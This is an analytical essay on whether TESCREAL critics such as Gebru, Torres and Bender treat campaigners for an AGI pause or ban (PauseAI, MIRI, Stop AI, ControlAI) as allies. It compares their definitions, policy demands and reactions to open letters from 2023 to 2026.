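# Do TESCREAL critics see campaigners against AGI as allies or as part of the AGI project?

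## The TESCREAL critique and the campaigns to stop AGI

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it to name what they see as the worldview behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they consider AI safety research part of that worldview. Since 2023, people with roots in AI safety have founded or joined campaigns to pause or ban AGI. Some campaigners lobby legislators, some march, and police have arrested a few for blocking the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Gebru and Torres also want researchers to stop trying to build AGI, but the two camps quarrel, and it is not obvious whether the critics see the campaigners as allies.

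AGI usually means a hypothetical AI system able to do any intellectual task a human can, but Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that no agreed definition exists. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI may not stay hypothetical for much longer. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that far exceeds humans in every important intellectual ability.

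Campaigners differ on how they distinguish "AGI" from "superintelligence". Stop AI, a protest group in San Francisco, uses "AGI" for a system more intelligent than any one person across all domains. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill announced in September 2026, counts a system as superintelligence even if it only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. A ban on "superintelligence" can therefore cover less capable systems than a ban on "AGI".

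AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, and it grew largely out of concern about human extinction. Its central problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that its builders, or humanity, intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, divides alignment into two problems in its position statement, *The Problem*. Outer alignment is choosing the right goal, and inner alignment is getting any chosen goal into the system. Inner alignment is hard because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. MIRI considers both problems unsolved and inner alignment the more fundamental.

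### The critics

Gebru came to the subject from research on bias and other harms of AI systems already in use. She left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

In *The Media Is Failing Us*, a newsletter article addressed to journalists, Torres (2026) says they were an active member of the TESCREAL movement from 2009 to 2019. They also cite a 2023 survey that ranks them sixth among the most prolific authors on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-run future). Torres is therefore a good witness to what people in these circles believed up to 2019, but their experience is weaker evidence about the campaigners of 2026, most of whose organisations did not exist when Torres left.

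DAIR's *TESCREAL* page dates the term to 2023. Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They trace the drive for AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. Gebru shares responsibility for that paper but not for the newsletter, which is Torres's own.

The seven ideologies, in the order of the letters, are these:

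- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves far beyond present human limits, with indefinitely long lives or new senses, for instance.
- Extropianism: an early organised form of transhumanism, dating from the late 1980s, with a libertarian bent and a faith in open-ended growth.
- Singularitarianism: machine intelligence will at some point improve at a runaway pace, and people should work to bring that moment about and make it go well.
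- Cosmism, in its modern version: humans should merge with their machines and spread minds through the universe.
- Rationalism: here not the philosophical school but an internet community, formed around the writings of MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better and worries a great deal about AI.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can with their money and time.
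- Longtermism: since most people who will ever live may live in the far future, improving that future is a moral priority.

According to Torres, a shared view of where history should go unites them. In this view, humanity builds ASI, re-engineers itself, and fills the universe with posthumans, which are descendants or creations of humans that differ radically from humans, such as minds running on computers. Torres holds that every major company in the ASI race emerged directly from this movement and that profit became a serious motive only after ChatGPT.

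Not everyone finds the TESCREAL grouping informative. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan goes through the ideologies one at a time and asks whether the label is useful. Even Globaia, in a sympathetic summary, cautions that people associated with these ideologies do not all hold every view in the bundle. This matters when someone applies the acronym to an individual. A person who gives a tenth of their income to malaria charities on effective altruist grounds does not necessarily support creating digital minds around other stars.

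### The campaigns

MIRI fears that alignment will fail. Torres also fears that it will succeed. In Torres's view, an ASI aligned with the TESCREAL worldview would probably end the human species too, because posthumans would replace it. Whether a campaigner wants ASI later or never therefore matters a good deal in judging them. A conditional ban is meant to be lifted once a stated condition holds, such as proof of safety, while a permanent ban has no such condition.

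In its proposal, PauseAI (2025) asks for "a temporary pause" on training the most powerful general AI systems, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* summarises the demand as a global halt to frontier AI development until the same two conditions are met. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. Its name came from an open letter published two months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads, is a separate organisation.

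The pause may not be temporary. In an earlier version of the proposal, PauseAI (2024) granted that alignment might prove unsolvable and said that governments should in that case never allow the training of such systems. In 2026, da Rui and Fournes left that possibility open in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, writing that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" it knows how to control them. They want a binding international treaty to hold the pause in place, but they also call the pause an instrument and would replace it if they found a better one.

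MIRI works on what such a treaty might contain. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which links it by name to singularitarianism, the S in TESCREAL. Its research leadership now puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead jointly. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The limit would immediately restrict developers, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the proposed maximum. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s,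 a leading AI chip, outside monitored facilities. It would restrict research that leads towards artificial superintelligence but let people go on using existing models.

The halt might last decades, but the word "premature" in the title is deliberate. In its *Summary* (April 2026) of an earlier paper on governance, MIRI called a global halt the only sufficient response, with development to resume when "the field is advanced enough to build powerful systems safely". MIRI believes this is possible in principle and calls it a long-term hope.

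Stop AI denies that AGI could ever be built safely. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in 2024 after Elmore expelled them from PauseAI, where they had pushed for illegal protests. Stop AI argues in its proposal that nobody should ever build an AGI, because no experiment could show that it will stay safe forever and never want something that leads to human extinction. No technology would meet such an extreme standard of proof, and the argument depends entirely on the size of the stakes. The group's main disagreement with MIRI is over whether the problem has a solution at all. Stop AI would even require the staff of a new federal AI agency to believe that controlling AGI is impossible.

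Stop AI wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It also wants a compute cap that would start at 10^25 operations and later fall to 10^12. A modern laptop's graphics chip performs 10^12 operations in about a second, so the lower cap, if Stop AI means it literally, would rule out almost any neural network. The proposal seems to confuse the total number of operations with the number per second. The group's other demands have little to do with extinction. It wants to ban AI-generated images and text, the use of AI in mass surveillance, and uses where biased data leads a system to misclassify people.

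That second list has since become more central. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, reported that Stop AI still wanted a permanent, binding ban on both AGI and ASI, but had new leaders and talked less about doom. One of the new leaders, Wynd Kaufmyn, blamed the problem on "corporations running the world". Both founders had left, Kirchner after he allegedly assaulted a colleague. In August 2026 International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that Kaufmyn was in jail for locking OpenAI's doors. Stop AI is also openly hostile to much of AI safety. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* recounts that one of its protesters took the stage at an effective altruism conference to abuse a speaker. The group has also attacked Yudkowsky online. Torres has publicly supported Stop AI.

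ControlAI campaigns mainly by briefing lawmakers, and says it has briefed more than 300 in four countries. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup led by Connor Leahy, who now directs ControlAI's American work. More than 100 British parliamentarians support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and praises specialised AI for science and medicine. Supporting the statement does not mean supporting ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK as a first step towards an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the bill in Parliament, but as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. ControlAI says on its website that nobody, anywhere, should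 create superintelligent AI. It neither names a condition for lifting the prohibition nor calls it permanent, so it fits neither category neatly.

Axios reported in September 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill he wrote with Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating and has set clear rules.

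### Four possible verdicts

A critic could reach several conclusions about one of these campaigners, and each would show up differently in what the critic writes and does.

A critic might see the campaigner as a convert, someone who once shared the TESCREAL picture of the future and has given it up, as Torres did in 2019. The critic would have to write that the campaigner no longer wants a posthuman civilisation. A change in the policies the campaigner supports isn't enough to show this, because someone can support a conditional ban and still want aligned ASI as much as ever.

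The critic might instead see a campaigner as a promoter of the technology. This is a claim about effects, so the critic would have to argue that warnings about an all-powerful machine advertise the companies' products or bring them money and recruits. Calling the campaigner a member of the TESCREAL movement does not establish this claim, because membership concerns beliefs, and someone with those beliefs may still damage the companies' plans.

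Actions are better evidence than words of whether a critic treats a campaigner as an ally of convenience. Such a critic would sign the same statement or join the same protest while still saying that the two disagree about the reasons for it. A friendly remark without joint action would not be enough. On MIRI's side, Scher and colleagues leave room for this kind of alliance, writing that others may support a halt even if misaligned AI does not worry them.

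Finally, the critic might think that the campaigner has the right demand for the wrong reason. The evidence would be a written endorsement of the pause or ban alongside a rejection of either the argument for it or the future the campaigner hopes to protect. Such a critic might well refuse to march with the campaigner. They might also believe that the campaigner's warnings help the companies despite the demand, and so judge the same person to be a promoter as well. A critic's view of Stop AI would help show which reason they object to. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, so a critic who objects to the exit clause, and to the aligned ASI it would eventually allow, should have no quarrel with the group. A critic who objects to the talk of extinction should still disagree with it, because its proposal lists human extinction first among the things a ban would prevent.

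## Where the theory places people who oppose AGI

Gebru and Torres wrote their 2024 paper to explain why people are trying to build AGI. They discuss opponents of AGI mainly as people who warn of disaster, and several of today's campaigns for a ban had barely begun when the paper came out. So it is worth checking whether each step of their argument applies to someone who fears AGI but is not building it.

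### From eugenics to AGI

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures in the movement to build AGI, journalists' investigations of projects and money, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism. This is good material for a claim about founders and funders, but weaker for one about the thousands of people who work for them. Gebru and Torres accept that many of those people do not share the ideologies.

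Gebru and Torres begin their history with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. First-wave eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. Governments enforced this idea, including California's, which forcibly sterilised people under a programme that lasted from 1909 to 1979. Transhumanism connects this history to the present. The biologist Julian Huxley named it in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, as Globaia recounts. By the 1990s, genetic engineering had made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation instead of breeding them over many. Gebru and Torres call the movement that formed around this possibility the second wave of eugenics.

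The link from there to AGI is Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and aimed for "transhuman AGI". In a 2023 conversation with Torres, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said she had already seen a link to eugenics but had not realised how direct it was.

Gebru and Torres also argue that eugenic attitudes survive in the TESCREAL communities, because a movement's origins alone prove little about its current members. They cite the importance these communities place on IQ and the support some members give Charles Murray, a political scientist known for contentious work on race and intelligence. One of their examples is a scoring system inside effective altruism that awarded points only for an IQ above 120. This may be a fair criticism of the communities, but it applies only partly to opponents of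 AGI. A eugenicist wants to produce superior beings. Someone who wants a permanent ban on ASI rejects one way of producing them, while someone who wants a conditional ban may only be putting it off.

The paper's case rests on people as well as ideas, because those who feared AGI and those who built it drew on the same small circle of donors. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and was also an early backer of the AI company DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was another early backer of DeepMind. Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2021, raised $704 million within a year, and $500 million of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's best-known donor.

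However, money is a rough guide to anyone's aims. Globaia's list of recipients puts a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, under Elon Musk's company xAI, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

### What the paper makes of warnings

Gebru and Torres describe the promise of an AGI utopia and the fear of an AGI apocalypse as two sides of the same coin, since both assume that a godlike machine is possible and close. Their example of someone who warns about AGI is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the "default outcome" of a misaligned AGI is doom but still thought that people should build an aligned one. In their abstract, they complain that researchers work on "safe AGI" without seriously asking whether anyone can or should build it. That is a reasonable complaint about Bostrom's position, but PauseAI,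 MIRI and Stop AI do ask whether anyone should build AGI, and for now they answer no.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, makes a stronger version of the argument. In this version, the threat of apocalypse drives members of the movement to develop AGI first. The paper mentions calls to stop only in a parenthesis, as temporary exceptions. This description fits Musk well, since he founded xAI three months after signing the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, but it does not fit people who have never tried to build AGI and don't want anyone else to build it either.

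The charge that "safety" helps people escape accountability is also mainly about companies. Gebru and Torres argue that a company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself an AI safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and concentrates power. A protest group has no products to excuse, but it can still draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. The paper gives the example of Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about present harms such as biometric surveillance by saying that once everyone is extinct, the other issues cease to matter. Stop AI does not treat present harms that way, since it wants to ban the use of AI in mass surveillance.

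### The argument from testing

The paper's engineering argument does not depend on transhumanism's influence in Silicon Valley. Engineers test a system against the job it is supposed to do, under the conditions in which people will use it. AGI is supposed to do any job under any conditions, so nobody can design such a test for it. Gebru and Torres think that the attempt to build AGI has already produced "unscoped" systems, which have no defined purpose, and that these are unsafe for the same reason. One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems, among many other tasks. Users soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense, some of it antisemitic, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

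Developers do test general systems for one danger at a time, and a series of such tests is better than nothing, but the tests only cover dangers that somebody thought of. How serious this is depends on what the system can do when it fails. Galactica produced bad text, while Stop AI, which makes a similar argument about proof, is worried about human extinction.

Gebru and Torres's closing call for "well-defined, well-scoped systems" rests on this argument. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper that cites them, also calls on the field to give up AGI as its guiding goal. MIRI's draft treaty is too lenient by this standard, because it would let people keep using existing general-purpose models. Stop AI comes closer to what the argument implies by demanding that governments destroy such models from the level of GPT-4 upwards. The argument also has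 no obvious place for MIRI's exit clause, because better alignment research might make an AGI obedient but would not give it a defined purpose to test it against.

On policy, the paper gives readers a reason to oppose AGI at least as firmly as most advocates of halting its development do. Whether it also makes those advocates part of the TESCREAL movement depends on what membership means.

### Belief, ties or effect

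One could decide membership by belief, ties or effect. Under a belief test, people belong if they want the posthuman future that the ideologies describe. Under a ties test, membership depends on where their ideas, colleagues and money came from. Under an effect test, they belong if their work helps the AGI project, whatever their beliefs or ties.

The 2024 paper defines the movement largely by belief but relies on affiliations for much of its evidence about individuals. Jaiswal lists four features that Gebru and Torres say the ideologies share. Two concern what people think, namely the hope of utopia together with the fear of apocalypse, and discriminatory attitudes. The other two are a common history with overlapping communities, and the influence that rich supporters buy. For individuals, the paper has a table of affiliations, and Globaia bases its own chart of who belongs where on that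 table. Effects matter a great deal to the paper's criticism of AGI, but they can't be its test of membership, because Gebru and Torres say that some people work towards AGI without subscribing to the worldview.

Torres has used both of the other tests, once in the same article. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which Torres wrote for Truthdig in 2023, first defines a TESCREAList as someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle" and later as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition is much wider. It would include a journalist who spent a year in the effective altruist and Rationalist communities and came away disgusted, even though the journalist endorses neither ideology.

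By October 2026 Torres had settled on defining TESCREALists by their beliefs. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) includes a post that calls TESCREAL a name for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley and a TESCREAList "just someone who accepts this worldview". This is the best of the definitions because it is the only one that lets people leave the movement. Torres spent ten years in it, and would still be a member under a ties test with no time limit. Torres also warns in public that ASI would probably end the human species, and would count as a member under an effect test that treated every such warning as advertising for the technology.

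Belief is hard to establish, though, and Torres sometimes relies on a prediction instead. In the same article, they distinguish people who want posthumans to replace humanity from people who want the two to live side by side, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres considers coexistence totally implausible because posthumans would have no use for a species that takes up space and resources. One of the examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that humans should die out, but argues that Amodei's hopes would lead to that outcome. Even if Torres is right that coexistence would not last, a person who wants it does not want extinction, and a belief test should record what they want.

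Gebru puts more emphasis on how people with these ideas have affected AI research. In the Truthdig conversation, she said they used to be on the fringe of the field, where she could avoid them. They then moved to the forefront of its funding, until she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. Her complaint would stand whatever they privately hoped for. She also remarked that the second half of the acronym, from Rationalism onwards, does not have to be transhumanist. She saw the utilitarian habit of maximising some quantity of value in all seven ideologies. So a campaigner who does not want posthumans could still belong to Gebru's bundle, but would fail Torres's 2026 test.

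### Four opponents of AGI

People who might sign the same petition get different results on the tests. The table includes two real people, Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio, and two types of people. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks.

| | Belief: wants a posthuman future | Ties: ideas, colleagues and money | Effect: helps the AGI project |
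|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes, to most of the seven ideologies | Helped to popularise the idea of superintelligence, now campaigns against building it |
| Yoshua Bengio | No clear sign of it | Some, mostly recent | Helped to invent the methods, now warns about them |
| Stop AI member with no transhumanist views | No | Indirect | Depends on whether talk of extinction promotes AI |
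| Trade unionist who signs a call for a ban | No | None, except through whoever organised the call | Depends on how the public reads the call |

Yudkowsky clearly belongs to the TESCREAL movement under both the belief test and the ties test, and his campaign for a conditional halt does not change that. He founded MIRI, took part in the Extropian movement and started LessWrong, the Rationalists' website. Torres treats Yudkowsky's hopes for a posthuman future as well documented.

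The tests give different results for Bengio. He made his career in university research on neural networks and turned to catastrophic risk in earnest only in 2023. Nothing in that career suggests a wish to fill the universe with digital minds. But LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop safer AI, took early money from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, and a strict ties test would count him as a member because of those grants. The effect test gives a stranger result, because his research on neural networks has done far more for the AGI project than any of his warnings could, and the same is true of many researchers who have no interest in these ideologies.

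The ties test is hard to apply to the Stop AI member because it is unclear how far back to trace a tie. The group's founders came out of PauseAI, whose largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, and the fear that an AGI would escape human control owes much to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. If getting an idea from the movement counts as a tie, however indirectly it arrived, then everyone persuaded by the argument belongs to the movement, including people who read it in a leaflet. A usable ties test needs a cut-off, and neither of Torres's 2023 definitions supplies one. Under the belief test, which needs no cut-off, the Stop AI member is an outsider.

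Suppose the trade unionist signed a call drafted by the Future of Life Institute out of worry that employers will use AI to cut jobs and wages, and may not care about extinction. The unionist does not want posthumans and has taken no money, but the signature supports a text that may describe superintelligence as imminent and all-powerful. If such descriptions help the companies, the signature helps them too, whatever the motive. If the call leads to a law that stops the companies, the signature has the opposite effect. An effect test therefore requires measuring which effect is larger, and the answer could change from one year to the next.

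Torres's 2026 definition therefore leaves three of these four people outside the movement, or probably outside it in Bengio's case.

### The objection that the label is too wide

Brennan thinks the acronym TESCREAL is useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen believes that people who delay AI are to blame for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would think the two parties agreed on nearly everything that matters, such as voting and the right to criticise rulers. "Liberal democracy" is a good name for what the parties share, and Brennan thinks TESCREAL can likewise give outsiders a name for what Yudkowsky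 and Andreessen share.

Brennan complains that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people in it. Brennan says it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Brennan thinks the quarrel over priorities is more about facts than philosophy. Someone who expects AI to drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who does not will worry more about climate change, so neither concern requires a theory about distant posthumans to explain it.

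James Hughes, a former head of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh objected from the left in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles, and argued that it overlooks a long left-wing tradition of hoping that technology will transform human life. Their objection weakens any suggestion that the movement has a single politics. It does less to weaken the claim about the future, since a socialist and a libertarian can both look forward to posthumans and disagree about who should pay for them. Sirius, who describes himself as a longtime associate of transhumanism, also raises doubts in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, where he asks Torres whether many people really accept the whole bundle.

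Torres said in 2023 that the disagreements between "doomers" and "accelerationists" are real but fall within one movement. In the Truthdig conversation they said that the two groups share a vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres saying something similar about effective altruists and accelerationists, whose visions of the future they call "more or less identical". Torres's Truthdig article compares the ideologies to suburbs that have grown into one another until nobody can see where one ends.

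This grouping works for Yudkowsky and Andreessen, and Brennan's list of shared premises supports it. But it treats the disagreement that matters most for policy as secondary. Two people who want the same future can still support opposite laws if one of them thinks that building AGI now would kill everyone. A legislator drafting a ban therefore has good reason to invite only that person, even though a historian of ideas has good reason to discuss the two together.

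In a later FAQ about the acronym, Torres responded to the charge of lumping people together by writing that they had never claimed that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList. Effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare, and have no interest in AGI or longtermism, would not count. This concession does not cover Brennan's example of an effective altruist who worries about AGI and is not a transhumanist. Many halt advocates could be in the same position. Torres's 2026 definition would exclude such a person, provided that Torres applies it to what the person believes about the future and does not infer that belief from their fear of AGI.

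## How the critics reacted to open letters and declarations, 2023 to 2026

A critic can sign an open letter, attack it or ignore it. A signature is good evidence that the critic will work with people whose reasons they reject. Silence is much weaker evidence, since people leave letters unsigned for many reasons, and often nobody asked them to sign. Gebru and Torres had at least six prominent occasions to react between March 2023 and September 2026, as the demands grew from a six-month pause to a permanent ban.

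So did Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender has written with Gebru about language models but did not co-write the TESCREAL paper. She mainly criticizes hype, and she thinks that people who promise miracles from AI and people who predict doom both exaggerate what the systems can do. Torres, by contrast, takes the danger of ASI seriously.

### A six-month pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One of its questions, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), was whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The institute added that such decisions should not fall to "unelected tech leaders", although several of them signed. Fortune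 (2023) reported that the first 1,100 or so signatories included Musk, Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, who then ran Conjecture. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Open Letters* page.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter made a modest demand. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the pause would not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market.

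The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper on large language models at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google. Within days, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real from synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas, Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to the summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

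They also objected to who had written the letter. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted, they called the institute a "longtermist organization", broadly aligned with a future in which people "become radically enhanced posthumans, colonize space, and create trillions of digital people". This was a short version of the TESCREAL argument, which Gebru and Torres published in full a year later. The description has some basis, since Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) looks forward to intelligent life spreading through the universe. However, it doesn't fit the letter itself, in which the institute presented replacement by nonhuman minds as a danger. The four were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed, which suggests that they did not think all the signatories were longtermists.

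Mitchell told Reuters it was unclear what the letter meant by "more powerful than GPT4" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute's FAQs referred instead to models "larger" than GPT-4, which was hardly clearer because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. Mitchell also said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She thought the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, who included the Musk Foundation, a major donor.

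Bender herself was blunter on Twitter. She was glad that the signatories worried about machines flooding the world with propaganda, but called the questions that followed "unhinged" hype. She wondered whether a truce might at least appeal to people who believed they were really building AI.

The four who replied to the letter rejected its premise that the public can only choose how fast the AI race should go. They wanted rules for the companies already selling AI systems, and were not backing the pause for different reasons. Torres did not work on "Stochastic Parrots" and so did not co-write the reply. But Torres's view in 2023 that "doomers" and "accelerationists" belong to one movement made it hard to treat the letter as a break with that movement.

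### One sentence about extinction

Two months later the Center for AI Safety said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (Goudarzi, 2023).

The statement did not ask anyone to stop building AGI, which helps explain how the heads of two companies building it could sign. The critics could therefore attack the statement without opposing a halt. They could even have attacked it as too weak, because it let executives express concern and carry on building AGI.

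Torres objected that harms to marginalised people never attract signatures like these. Torres attributes the difference to Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which Torres reads as covering any event that would prevent a posthuman utopia. By that definition, extinction is an existential catastrophe because nobody would remain to build the utopia, but a disaster that ruins the lives of a billion poor people is not one if the rest of humanity can recover. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, describes Hassabis as a TESCREAList, so the explanation might apply to at least one prominent signatory.

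But the signatures make sense without that explanation. People who have never heard of Bostrom do not want to die or lose their children, and they worry about pandemics and nuclear war for the same reason. Torres's observation is stronger as a criticism of whose suffering gets attention than as evidence of what each signatory wants for the distant future.

Gebru went further about one signatory, remarking that Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the pause letter, had fully aligned himself with the TESCREAL bundle. His funders and his fear of AI support her claim, but Torres's 2026 definition also requires a hope for posthumans, and Bengio has shown no clear sign of that. Gebru and Torres may therefore disagree about the most eminent scientist on the halt side, even though they wrote the paper together.

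### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The critics' complaints in 2023 rested on the assumption that warnings about extinction would draw journalists' and lawmakers' limited attention away from less dramatic problems, such as biased hiring systems and underpaid data workers. Companies could then avoid rules for the products they already sell by discussing rules for machines that do not exist yet. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) applies this reasoning to the recent warnings, arguing that the threat of an AI apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation.

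Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) describes another way talk of all-powerful AI could do damage. Overstating what AI can do, it argues, encourages hospitals and armies to use it before it is ready and makes people unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. On this account, exaggeration directly causes some of the present harm, whether or not it also distracts from the rest.

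People on the safety side usually answer that societies can deal with more than one problem. When the extinction statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the choice was "yes/and" rather than "either/or", and named systemic bias and misinformation among the risks that need attention. The Future of Life Institute offered something more concrete in October 2023, when it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The letter, on "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats", called for three specific US policies to address both. It shows that people who fear extinction will sign a text about current harms, but it is only a partial answer to Torres because it was far less well known than the extinction statement.

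In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophe and others headlines about AI's present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which participants generally cared about more.

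This is a serious problem for the crowding-out argument as a claim about the public. It is weaker evidence against the claim about lawmakers, because a committee hearing takes up scarce legislative time and reading a headline does not. A legislature that passes only one AI bill in a session may choose one on superintelligence and leave out hiring software. Testing this would require comparing the laws that passed with those that would have passed without the warnings, which is much harder than running a survey.

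### A ban with two conditions

The demand had grown a great deal by October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It set two conditions for lifting the prohibition. Scientists would have to agree broadly that development "will be done safely and controllably", and the plan would need "strong public buy-in".

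The argument had also changed. The statement's short introduction mentions economic obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of freedom and dignity, and national security before extinction. The signatories were also more varied. Prince Harry and Meghan signed alongside Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as O'Brien reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025). The statement's website has listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a separate Future of Life Institute page gives the total as 134,015.

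Supporters of the superintelligence statement disagreed about whether it called for a moratorium. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder, but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium in its newsletter. The safety-minded blogger TheZvi described the proposed halt as temporary in the headline *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

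One would expect Torres to object to the exit clause, because a scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe would not reassure someone who thinks a controllable one could still be used to replace humanity. Scientists might agree that the owners of a superintelligence can control it without considering whether those owners want to create posthumans.

The condition about public buy-in partly answers that worry, since most people presumably don't want their species replaced. A public that understood the TESCREAL vision could refuse consent however good the engineering was. The campaigners' own polling, which TheZvi cites, found that 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent favoured the status quo. But the statement does not define "strong" buy-in or specify who would measure it, and public opinion could change if the companies offered people enough in return.

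Gebru, Torres and Bender do not seem to have commented publicly on the statement when it came out. Press reports about its famous signatories did not mention them either, but the list is so long that this is weak evidence that they didn't sign. In *The AI Con*, published earlier that year, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, treat AI's boosters and its doomers as promoting the same exaggerated story.

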